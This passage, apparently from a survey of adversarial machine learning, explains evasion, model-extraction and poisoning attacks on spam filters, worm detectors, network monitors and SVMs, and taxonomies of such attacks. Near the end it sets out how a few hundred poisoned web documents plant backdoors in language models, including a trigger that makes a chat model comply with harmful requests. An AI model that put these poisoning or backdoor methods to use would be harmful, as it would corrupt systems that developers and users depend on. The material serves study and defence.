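Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features reconstructs the filter's boundary and then looks for the smallest change that gets a message across it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary. Their result covers any classifier whose blocked or accepted messages form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. With a linear classifier, both sets are convex. A filter that blocks a message only when several linear tests all mark it as spam has a convex blocked set. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour has a convex accepted set.

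When the blocked set is convex and the cost function is linear, the attacker can test all the disguises that cost at most C by querying only some of them. These messages form a diamond-shaped region around his advertisement. At each corner, he has spent all of C on raising or lowering a single feature, so D features give 2D corners. If the filter blocks every corner, then by convexity it also blocks everything between them, and any disguise that works must cost more than C. If it accepts a corner, he has found a disguise that costs C.

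Suppose that in the "free refinance" example, fractional amounts are allowed and every change has the same cost per unit. At a cost of 2, the filter accepts the corner with two units of "thesis". At a cost of 1, it blocks all ten corners. The attacker next tries the geometric mean of the two costs, 1.41, and the filter again blocks all ten. At 1.68, it accepts the "thesis" corner. The minimum cost must therefore lie between 1.41 and 1.68 (it is 1.67), so the attacker has found a nearly optimal disguise without estimating any of the filter's weights.

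With 500 features and a minimum known to lie between 1 and 16, five rounds, or at most 5,000 queries, are enough to come within 10% of it. Nelson and colleagues also described a version that uses fewer queries by examining one direction closely before checking the others. To come within 1%, it needs at most about 7,000 queries instead of 9,000. They proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, so there is limited room for improvement.

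A convex accepted set is harder to search, because the accepted message closest to the original spam may not be at a corner. For this case they used a method that takes a random walk through the accepted messages and repeatedly cuts away the part of the set that is too far from the original. The number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. That is polynomial, but with 500 features the fifth power is about 31 trillion, which is more test messages than any spammer could send.

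Recovering the entire boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries, so evading a classifier with such a boundary is easier than recovering it. But *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, reports that recovering a linear classifier takes no more queries than evading it.

The results also depend on how the attacker measures the change to a message. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), an extended paper published in a journal in 2012, considered straight-line distance. The messages within a given distance of the original then form a ball, which has no corners to test. If the blocked set is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. With 500 features, even finding a disguise within twice the minimum distance could take more than 10³¹ queries.

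### Obstacles in practice

All of these theorems assume that the attacker knows the features and can test any combination of their values. A spammer can only test actual e-mails, so he can't try a message with 1.68 occurrences of "thesis". If he doesn't know how the filter turns text into features, he may also be unable to produce the message he wants to test. The Hotmail experiment suggests that partial knowledge can be enough, since the spammer succeeded in most runs with 1,000 of the filter's 290,000 features.

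Queries cost money and attract attention. Nelson and colleagues noted that attackers can open several accounts or spread their tests over time, though both take extra effort. Their own method tests only variations of the advertisement the spammer wants to deliver, which makes the spammer's intentions easy to guess. They accepted this because they wanted to find the best possible attack rather than a discreet one.

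The provider may also retrain the filter on the test messages. If the provider labels all of them as spam, the filter may block more legitimate mail, as in Stern and colleagues' experiment, so testing the filter can damage it.

Another possible defence is to make the answers partly random, so that each query reveals less. Nelson and colleagues did not know whether this provably increases the number of queries needed. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a related question: how well an attacker can copy a filter that chooses at random between two classifiers for each message. If the classifiers disagree about a fraction Δ of messages, and the filter uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy will differ from the filter's answers at a rate of

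Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

even if he has unlimited data. For two classifiers that disagree about 10% of messages and are equally likely to be used, this is 5%. But two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, and including an inaccurate one makes the filter worse at its job. In experiments on e-mail from the company Enron, the benefit of random choice faded as the defender's training set grew and the two classifiers became more alike. Vorobeychik and Li concluded that the defender should usually choose between them with equal probability if attacks are targeted, and always use the better one if they are indiscriminate.

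### From ACRE to black-box attacks and model extraction

For filters that always give the same answer to the same message, Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy of it from its answers. They presented this as a broad generalisation of the work on ACRE, and as a practical answer to which classifiers are easy to evade. But the copy only has to agree with the original on most messages from some distribution. A disguised advertisement may be so rare in that distribution that the copy misclassifies it, and then the smallest disguise that fools the copy will fail against the real filter.

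In what researchers now call a black-box attack, an attacker searches for misclassified inputs using only a system's answers. Building a copy of the system from those answers is called model extraction. Both lines of work took up questions that Nelson and colleagues had left open. One was how much more an attacker learns if the system reveals a score as well as a label. If it does, an attacker can recover all the weights of a linear classifier with D features in D + 1 queries. For the example filter, an empty message and one message for each of the five words would be enough. Another question was how an attacker could plan queries using his own classifier trained on similar data, now called a surrogate model. In 2025 and 2026, these questions arise for any AI model that a company offers online with secret parameters, because every customer can query it. The guarantees for linear and convex-inducing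 classifiers do not extend to the neural networks behind such services, because in general neither side of a network's boundary is convex.

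## Poisoning: corrupting the data a working system learns from

A spammer who evades a filter has to disguise every message he sends, because evasion leaves the filter's weights unchanged. If the filter learns from the mail it receives, he can instead change the weights by poisoning the training data. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), such attacks can target classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use, especially if nobody checks the labels.

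### What a poisoner wants and what he controls

Kearns and Li's adversary could choose both the examples and their labels, and his goal was to cause errors of any kind. A poisoner has a specific goal, such as keeping a competitor's offer out of someone's inbox, and limited means of reaching it. He can choose the words of the e-mails he sends, but the recipient labels them and will probably label spam as spam.

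Correct labels don't prevent the attack, as Stern and colleagues' experiment with common words showed. A poisoner also may not need many messages. Suppose someone sends the owner of the example filter 70 more spam messages containing "meeting". The word then occurs in 80 of 1,070 spam messages, or 7.5%, compared with 4% of ham, and its weight rises from −2 to about +0.9. The 70 messages are only 3.4% of the enlarged training set, but they outnumber the 40 ham messages from which the filter had learned that "meeting" is a good word.

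A poisoner can also attack many words with the same messages. The table shows what happens if each of the 70 contains all five of the filter's words.

| Word | Original weight | Weight after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| refinance | +3 | +3.8 |
| free | +2 | +2.4 |
| Tuesday | −1 | +1.1 |
| meeting | −2 | +0.9 |
| thesis | −3 | +0.8 |

The filter no longer has any good words. Even 37 such messages, 1.8% of the enlarged training set, would have given all five words positive weights.

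### Worms that mislead their own detectors

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. Defenders can stop it by blocking traffic that contains its signature, a set of byte strings found in every copy. Polygraph, a system that James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published in 2005, learned signatures from a pool of worm samples and a pool of harmless traffic. It worked even if the worm scrambled most of its code in each copy, because some strings had to stay the same for the worm to break into a computer.

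In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, Polygraph. Its simplest learner built a signature from every string that all the worm samples had in common. A worm's author can exploit this by adding useless strings, called red herrings, to each copy. In one version of the attack, every copy at first contains the same 400 red herrings, so the signature requires all of them. The worm then drops one red herring, and the signature misses every new copy until the learner collects a new copy and updates the signature. The worm then drops another.

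This version requires the worm to find out when the signature has changed. A second version avoids that by including each of α red herrings in each copy with probability p. After s samples, about α × pˢ red herrings have by chance appeared in every sample and become part of the signature. A new copy gets through unless it contains all of them, so the expected share of copies that the signature misses is

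1 − p^(α × pˢ)

With 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, the signature still misses 70% of copies after 100 samples. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real web server exploit, hiding the red herrings in 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway.

They then simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while the learner monitored 1,000 internet addresses. Without red herrings, the learner needed five samples, and the worm infected 4,990 computers before the signature stopped it. The worm infected 330,000 computers with the first version of the attack and 305,000 with the second, at p = 0.999. The simulation favoured the defenders, because every new signature reached all computers instantly. Another system, Hamsa, stopped adding strings once a signature caused few enough false alarms. Under the second attack, it missed only 5% of copies in the conditions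 where Polygraph missed 70%.

Polygraph also had a naive Bayes learner, which set its threshold according to the scores of harmless traffic. Red herrings that never occurred in harmless traffic left that threshold unchanged, so they did not help the worm. Newsome and colleagues defeated this learner with strings that occur together in a small share of harmless traffic. Suppose there are ten such strings, each found in 5% of harmless requests, and each worm copy carries three of them chosen at random. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples, so the learner multiplies the odds of a worm by 6 for each one it finds. For a harmless request containing all ten strings, it multiplies the odds by 6¹⁰, while for a worm copy it multiplies them by 6³ and by whatever factor the worm's essential strings contribute. The harmless request therefore scores higher than the worm unless those essential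 strings occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 harmless requests. When the harmless request does score higher, the learner must either block such requests or let the worm through, however many samples it collects.

All the training labels in these attacks were correct. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading worm signature generators using deliberate noise injection*, had independently attacked Polygraph by getting harmless traffic into the pool of worm samples. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that defenders could prevent that attack by checking whether each sample takes over a computer, but that such checks would not stop red herrings.

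### Making SpamBayes block legitimate mail

Newsome and colleagues suggested that spam containing the vocabulary of job offers could make a filter block real offers, but did not test this. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested similar attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on all the mail its members received. They also assumed that the attacker could write any text in the body of a message but could not choose its headers, and that the organisation always labelled the attacker's messages as spam.

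In the dictionary attack, each message contains a long list of words. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message never weakens the effect of the others. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings that the dictionary lacked.

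They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. After they added 101 messages containing the Usenet list, about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham. They judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. The attack had little effect on how the filter classified spam, but a user who turns the filter off in frustration will see all the spam.

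The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were extremely long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many words as the 10,000 original messages combined. Those 204 messages, 2% of the training set, contained 86% of its words.

The focused attack is meant to block one particular message. A dishonest contractor might send spam to a customer containing the names of rival companies and their products, so that the customer's filter blocks the rivals' bids. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and simulated an attacker who could guess only some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. They gave the 300 messages as 16% of the original mailbox, but the mailbox held 5,000 messages, which makes it 6%.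 With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their mistakes. It does this five times and rejects the message if it adds too many mistakes on average. Every dictionary attack message caused the filter to misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages, while the increase was never more than 4.4 for any of 120 ordinary spam messages. A cutoff between the two figures caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

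This was a small preliminary test, and Nelson and colleagues expected attacks with fewer words to be harder to detect. RONI also failed against the focused attack. The target message has not arrived yet, so it cannot be among the test messages, and the attack does little harm to other messages.

They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds after each retraining. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so a higher threshold might still separate them. With this defence, SpamBayes never labelled ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that RONI might be worth adding to the filter, and another user replied that he already did something similar intuitively when he chose training messages by hand.

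### Teaching a network monitor to ignore an attack

Poisoning can also prepare for a later attack. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a monitor that internet providers could use to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The monitor learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when new traffic differs too much from it.

The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Each measurement is a list of the traffic volumes on all the network's links at one moment. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so on Abilene, an American research network, four directions accounted for most of the variation. The monitor treats variation along these directions as normal. It splits each new measurement into a part that lies along them and a remainder, and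 raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

An attacker can exploit this by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the route he plans to flood. If he varies the amount, traffic on that route will seem naturally irregular. One of PCA's directions then shifts towards the route, and more of the later flood counts as normal variation. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can add a fixed amount of chaff at random times. One who can see the traffic on his own link can increase the variation more by adding chaff when the link is already busy. To find out how much damage was possible, Rubinstein and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could see all present and future traffic and add chaff anywhere, though they considered this unrealistic.

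In the group's preliminary results, the monitor missed 4% of attacks when it was trained on clean data. Chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic along the target route doubled this rate, and 10% raised it to 24%. Because providers retrained the monitor every week, an attacker could do more by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week, so that retraining led the monitor to classify each increase as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the Boiling Frog attack. With weekly increases of 5%, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

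Their defence, Antidote, replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. A few extreme values cannot dominate this measure. Suppose a link carries 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units of traffic in five successive hours. The variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker adds 18 units in the last hour, the variance rises to about 68, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. Antidote also set its alarm threshold differently, because large deviations occur naturally more often than the original method assumed.

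With moderate amounts of chaff, the original monitor performed close to random guessing. Antidote performed much better under poisoning and about as well as the original without it. Its advantage depends on the attacker having limited access, because someone who controlled the traffic in most hours could also move the median. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of detector, which measures how far new data lie from the average of earlier data. An unconstrained attacker could poison it effectively, but constraints on the attacker could make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

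### Calculating the most damaging training example

Nelson and colleagues could deduce the best attack message because SpamBayes scores each word separately. Training a support vector machine (SVM) sets all its weights together, so the effect of a new training example depends on all the others. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found damaging examples by calculation.

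The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem belongs to the developer, who trains the SVM on the original data plus the attacker's example and obtains the weights with the lowest training loss. The outer problem is the attacker's, who wants the example x that makes the retrained SVM do worst on a separate set of validation examples:

maximise over x: Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ × scoreₓ(xₖ))

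Here scoreₓ is the score from the SVM retrained with x, and the sum covers the validation examples xₖ with their correct labels yₖ. The SVM minimises the same loss in training.

The attack is easier to follow in a simpler classifier that gives each message a single number and places its threshold halfway between the average ham and the average spam. Suppose nine ham messages average −2 and nine spam messages average +2, so the threshold is 0. The attacker adds one message with value x, labelled spam. The spam average becomes (18 + x)/10, and the retrained threshold is x/20 − 0.1. Lowering x by 1 therefore moves the threshold 0.05 closer to the ham. At x = −10, the threshold is −0.6, and the classifier now blocks any ham between −0.6 and 0.

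An SVM has no such simple formula, but its solution usually changes smoothly when one example moves slightly. The examples that lie exactly on the edge of the SVM's margin, 1 point from the threshold, must stay there as the weights adjust. This condition gives linear equations that the attacker can use to calculate how the weights will respond, and therefore which direction to move his example to increase the validation loss fastest. He moves it a small step, updates the SVM and repeats the calculation until the loss stops rising. This procedure is called gradient ascent. The steps must be small because the equations change whenever an example enters or leaves the edge of the margin. The loss can also have several peaks, so the method may stop at an example that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

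Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, using SVMs trained on 100 images each to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. The attacker started with a copy of a genuine image under the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, then adjusted its pixels. During the attack, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1. In the runs they showed, one such image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Mislabelling the image without changing its pixels did much less damage.

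The results varied a lot between runs, partly because the training sets were small. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the learning method and the training data, though he could substitute similar data. They considered it a more important limitation that they had assumed the attacker controls the label, because the users of a spam filter decide what counts as spam. The calculation also produces a list of feature values. For an image these are the pixels, but an e-mail with the desired features may be hard or impossible to write.

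### What the theory of malicious errors missed

Kearns and Li proved that an adversary who controls 1% of the training data can force an error of about 1% on any learner. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham when attack messages made up 1% of its training set, and one attack image among 101 training images gave an SVM an error of 15% to 20%. These higher errors are consistent with the bound, which is a minimum that holds even for the best possible learner. At the same rate of corruption, a learner that searched for the rule with the fewest disagreements could have kept its error to about 4%, provided that some rule in its class fitted the honest data perfectly. SpamBayes instead keeps separate counts for thousands of words, most of them rare, so an attacker can overwhelm any of these counts with a small share of the mail.

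The theory also gives little weight to errors on rare messages. The focused attack blocks a single message, perhaps one in 100,000, so it barely changes the average error, even when that message is a bid and the company loses a contract because it never arrived.

Polygraph's red herrings do not count as malicious errors, because every sample was a genuine worm with the correct label. The worm's author changed the distribution after the learner had finished, which the PAC model rules out. Kearns and Li's theory came closer to the attack by Perdisci and colleagues. It showed that learners of required features are extremely fragile if they see only positive examples, and Polygraph's simplest learner took its signature from the worm samples alone. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) later extended the theory to this problem. According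 to Rubinstein and colleagues, Venkataraman, Blum and Song used red herring attacks and older results on learning from queries to derive lower bounds for learning worm signatures.

Rubinstein and colleagues complained that theorists often assumed an all-knowing adversary who produced all the data, an assumption that did not fit many practical threats. A guarantee that holds under this assumption is stronger, but the assumption is little help in choosing between attacks. A developer also needs to know who can add training data, who labels it and how the learner uses it.

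### Whether anyone poisoned real filters

In all of these experiments, researchers ran the attacks themselves on stored data or in simulations. They showed that poisoning would work under stated conditions, not that criminals were using it. Newsome and colleagues noted that no system for learning worm signatures was yet in wide use, so worm authors had little reason to attack one. Spam filters were in wide use, but Nelson and colleagues reported no case of spammers poisoning one this way.

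Spammers' incentives may explain the lack of reported cases. Stern and colleagues expected their version of the attack to fail because all the major spammers would have to take part. The dictionary attack removes that obstacle, since one sender could easily supply 101 messages. But if the victim turns off his filter, every other spammer benefits as much as the attacker. The focused attack has a clearer motive, because the contractor who blocks a rival's bid keeps the benefit. It would also be hard to notice, because the victim sees only some odd spam and never learns that a message is missing. The lack of reported cases is therefore better evidence against mass poisoning than against targeted attacks.

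### A constant number of documents in language models

Large language models learn from text collected from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier experiments on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would have to write more text to poison a larger model, because larger models need more training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need more poisoned text for larger models.

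They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the training text.

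The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. At the earlier rate of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

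Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples required changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

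The way SpamBayes scores words shows how the number of examples needed to poison a learner can stay constant as its training set grows. SpamBayes starts every word at a neutral score and moves the score towards the evidence as it sees more messages containing that word. Suppose the neutral score is 0.5 and counts as much as one message. If a made-up word appears in nine poisoned spam messages and nowhere else, its score is (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95, whether the training set has two thousand or two million messages. Adding clean mail doesn't lower the score because none of it contains the word. For an ordinary word such as "meeting", the poisoner has to match the word's rate in legitimate mail, so in the example filter, raising its score to neutral takes 32 messages in a training set of 2,000 but about 313 in one of 20,000.

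A backdoor trigger resembles the made-up word, but neural networks have no such simple formula. Souly and colleagues established the pattern by experiment, not derivation. They noted that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

A constant number of poisoned examples therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the training set as the set grows. At 0.00016%, the malicious error bound guarantees the adversary almost no damage, and a backdoored model may make almost no errors on ordinary text. But the attacker also chooses the later input, which the PAC model does not allow. He can type the trigger whenever he likes, so a low error rate on ordinary inputs gives no protection against him. A theory of this attack would have to be based on the number of examples needed to teach a model one rare behaviour, and assume that the attacker controls the later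 input.

Language models also remove the obstacle that Biggio and colleagues considered most important. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, so nobody labels the examples separately, and whoever writes a document supplies both the trigger and the response.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves and relied on earlier work for the claim that outsiders could do so through public websites. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage would survive the training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they considered earlier findings on this inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they left open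 whether more complicated behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in particular situations, would need more than a few hundred documents.

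## The classification of attacks and the forming of a research field

Before 2006, researchers mostly treated corrupted training data and disguised spam as separate problems. Kearns and Li's adversary could corrupt training examples but not the examples a classifier was given afterwards, while the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game faced a filter trained on mail the spammer had not tampered with. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put both problems into one classification, which later researchers extended and partly renamed.

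### Three axes

The Berkeley researchers sorted attacks along three axes:

- **Influence:** A causative attack changes the classifier by way of its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and finds or exploits mistakes that the classifier already makes.
- **Security violation:** An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
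- **Specificity:** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any input from a broad class, such as any spam that gets through. Many attacks fall somewhere in between.

Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues changed the definitions slightly in *The security of machine learning* (2010). In 2006 they had defined an exploratory attack as an attempt to discover something about the classifier, for example by probing it. This covered a spammer who sends test messages but not one who guesses at good words. The 2010 definition covers both. The 2010 paper also ties availability attacks mainly to false positives.

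The table places the attacks from earlier sections, mostly as the Berkeley group placed them.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good words added to spam | exploratory | integrity | either |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | causative | availability | indiscriminate |
| Focused attack on SpamBayes | causative | availability | targeted |
| Red herrings in worm copies | causative | integrity | either |
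| Worm copies carrying strings from harmless traffic | causative | availability | either |
| Chaff sent before a flood of traffic | causative | integrity | targeted |

Under these definitions, Stern and colleagues' attack with common words is a causative availability attack. Kearns and Li's adversary belongs in all four causative classes because it may seek any kind of error.

Barreno and colleagues knew of few attacks on learning systems in the exploratory availability classes. In their example, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of his spam, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. This attack would work equally well on someone with no learned filter. They also suggested sending many pictures to a filter that analyses images slowly, which is closer to an attack on the learned part of the system.

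*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy to the list of violations. In a privacy attack, someone uses a classifier's answers to infer confidential information about its training data. For example, a stranger who tests words on the example filter and finds that "thesis" is a good word learns that the filter's owner probably works at a university.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the classification had also motivated their analysis of SpamBayes. Spammers' known attacks were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, which other researchers had already examined in detail, so the group turned to causative attacks.

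In 2006 Barreno and colleagues also matched defences to classes of attack, though they called this part speculative. They proposed regularisation against causative attacks, secrecy against exploratory attacks, and some randomness in the classifier against targeted attacks, which depend on the label of a single input. Vorobeychik and Li later also recommended randomness.

### Spoiling the training data in order to evade later

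A spammer might interfere with a filter's training this month so that his advertisement gets through next month. This attack is a form of poisoning, but it has the same purpose as evasion.

Suppose the example filter trains on its own decisions, and the spammer wants to send "free refinance", which scores +5. He first sends "free refinance thesis meeting", which scores 0 and passes as ham, so the filter adds it to its ham examples. After 101 such messages, the weight of "refinance" has fallen from +3 to about −0.3 and that of "free" from +2 to about +0.3. The two weights now add up to just under 0, so "free refinance" gets through on its own.

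If a spammer sends preparatory messages to train a filter to let later spam through, the Berkeley scheme classifies this as a causative integrity attack. "Causative" describes its influence, or method, and "integrity" describes the violation, or result. The preparatory messages would be exploratory attacks if the filter did not learn from them, and the spammer may not know whether it does. The classification therefore applies to an attack on a particular system, since the same message can belong to different classes depending on what the recipient's software does with it.

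The trick backfires if the recipient labels the mail, since he will mark the preparatory messages as spam. Barreno and colleagues described a version that avoids this, which they called "the spam foretold". The spammer first sends harmless messages containing the words of his future advertisement. For instance, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present cannot tell the two apart. The spammer must get the filter to train on the harmless version before his campaign starts, and words as suspicious as "Viagra" would be harder to pass off as harmless.

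They also described attacks as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. An exploratory attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the trained classifier's inputs, while a causative attacker chooses one procedure for the training data and another for those later inputs. The causative category therefore includes poisoning followed by evasion. A causative attacker may not be able to use the second procedure, as in the dictionary attack, where the spammer has no control over the legitimate mail he wants the filter to block.

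For one simple detector, Barreno and colleagues calculated how much poisoning such an attack needs. The detector accepts anything within a distance R of the average of its training data, and then adds what it has accepted to that data. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point outside this region. His best method is to submit points at the edge of the region, on the side facing his goal. If the detector already has n points, one more at the edge moves the average by R/(n + 1). Each attack point therefore has less effect than the one before it. Adding up these steps shows that moving the average by D times the radius, starting from N honest points, takes at least

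M = N × (e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the region by one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,100 for three. This calculation assumes that he knows the detector's exact state and that no honest data arrive during the attack. A real attacker would usually need more.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes an attacker's motives and capabilities. In the 2010 version of the Berkeley scheme, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often part of the training data. They chose this assumption partly because security researchers prefer to overestimate an attacker.

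In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (posted online in 2017), a group at the University of Cagliari objected that earlier researchers had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively. Wanting more precision, they modeled an attacker who acts rationally towards a goal, within the limits of his knowledge and his ability to alter data. They defined his goal using the Berkeley axes of violation and specificity.

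Biggio and Roli, both members of the group, divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and trains a surrogate on similar data to estimate the rest. They doubt the common claim that a black-box attacker knows nothing, because he knows at least what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what data its developers used and which changes might affect it.

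Capability covers whether the attacker can change training data or only later inputs, and what changes they can make. For example, someone who writes a malicious program can alter its code only in ways that keep it working. Once all these assumptions are fixed, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem, like the one Biggio and colleagues solved to poison a support vector machine. A developer can then generate the attack and measure the damage before releasing the system.

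The result is a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack. The example here uses six invented messages. The spams are "free", "refinance" and "free refinance", and the legitimate messages are "thesis", "free thesis" and "free meeting Tuesday". The table compares the example filter with one that keeps only the weights for "free" and "refinance". The spammer adds the most effective good words to every spam.

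| Good words added | Correct labels, all five weights | Correct labels, two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The smaller filter wrongly blocks two legitimate messages, but good words have no effect on it. A developer who tested only on unaltered mail would choose the full filter, which would be the worse choice if spammers could add two words. Lowd and Meek's two filters involved the same tradeoff on real data, since the more accurate one was also easier to evade.

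The reliability of such a curve depends on the simulated attack used to produce it. Biggio and Roli treat white-box tests as giving an upper bound on the damage, but this holds only if the tester's search finds the most damaging attack. The search used against support vector machines may not find it, which would make the classifier look safer than it is.

For classifiers with more than two classes, the Cagliari researchers also distinguished between attacks that aim for one specific wrong label and attacks that aim for any wrong label. Some later researchers call the first kind "targeted". An attack meant to give one particular photograph any wrong label is therefore targeted in the Berkeley sense but not in this newer one.

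### What the 2025 NIST taxonomy kept and added

The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy meant to give researchers and industry a common vocabulary. In the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) keep integrity, availability and privacy as the attacker's possible objectives. They replace the influence axis with the stage of the attack, and use "poisoning" during training and "evasion" after deployment in place of "causative" and "exploratory". The term "targeted" remains mainly in the name of one kind of poisoning.

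Some of the surviving terms have changed meaning. For the Berkeley group, integrity attacks caused false negatives and availability attacks mostly caused false positives. NIST defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system produce the output the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown as interference that keeps other users from getting timely and reliable service. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocks one chosen message, was a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley scheme, but under NIST's definitions it is targeted poisoning, which is an integrity violation.

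The newer definition of availability also adds real examples to classes that were nearly empty in the old scheme. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which use inputs chosen to make a neural network run slowly or use more energy. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries, much like in the flood of pictures that the Berkeley group had imagined.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by six capabilities. Five are the ability to query the model and control over the training data, later inputs, the model and the source code. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, since it describes attackers who can supply training examples but not choose their labels. NIST calls such attacks clean-label poisoning. The dictionary attack fits this description because the victim labels the attack messages correctly.

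The red herring attack on Polygraph looks like an older exception to the claim that backdoor attacks are the only known attacks that need control over both training data and later inputs. The worm's author had to change the later copies of the worm as well as the training data.

NIST's other additions reflect changes in how developers build and use models. Many developers now start from a model that someone else has trained, so NIST added a category for supply-chain attacks, in which the supplier's model already contains malicious changes. It also added a category for misuse of systems that generate text or images, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions to obtain harmful output. The Berkeley scheme had no such category because it dealt with classifiers that separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

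### How the researchers came together

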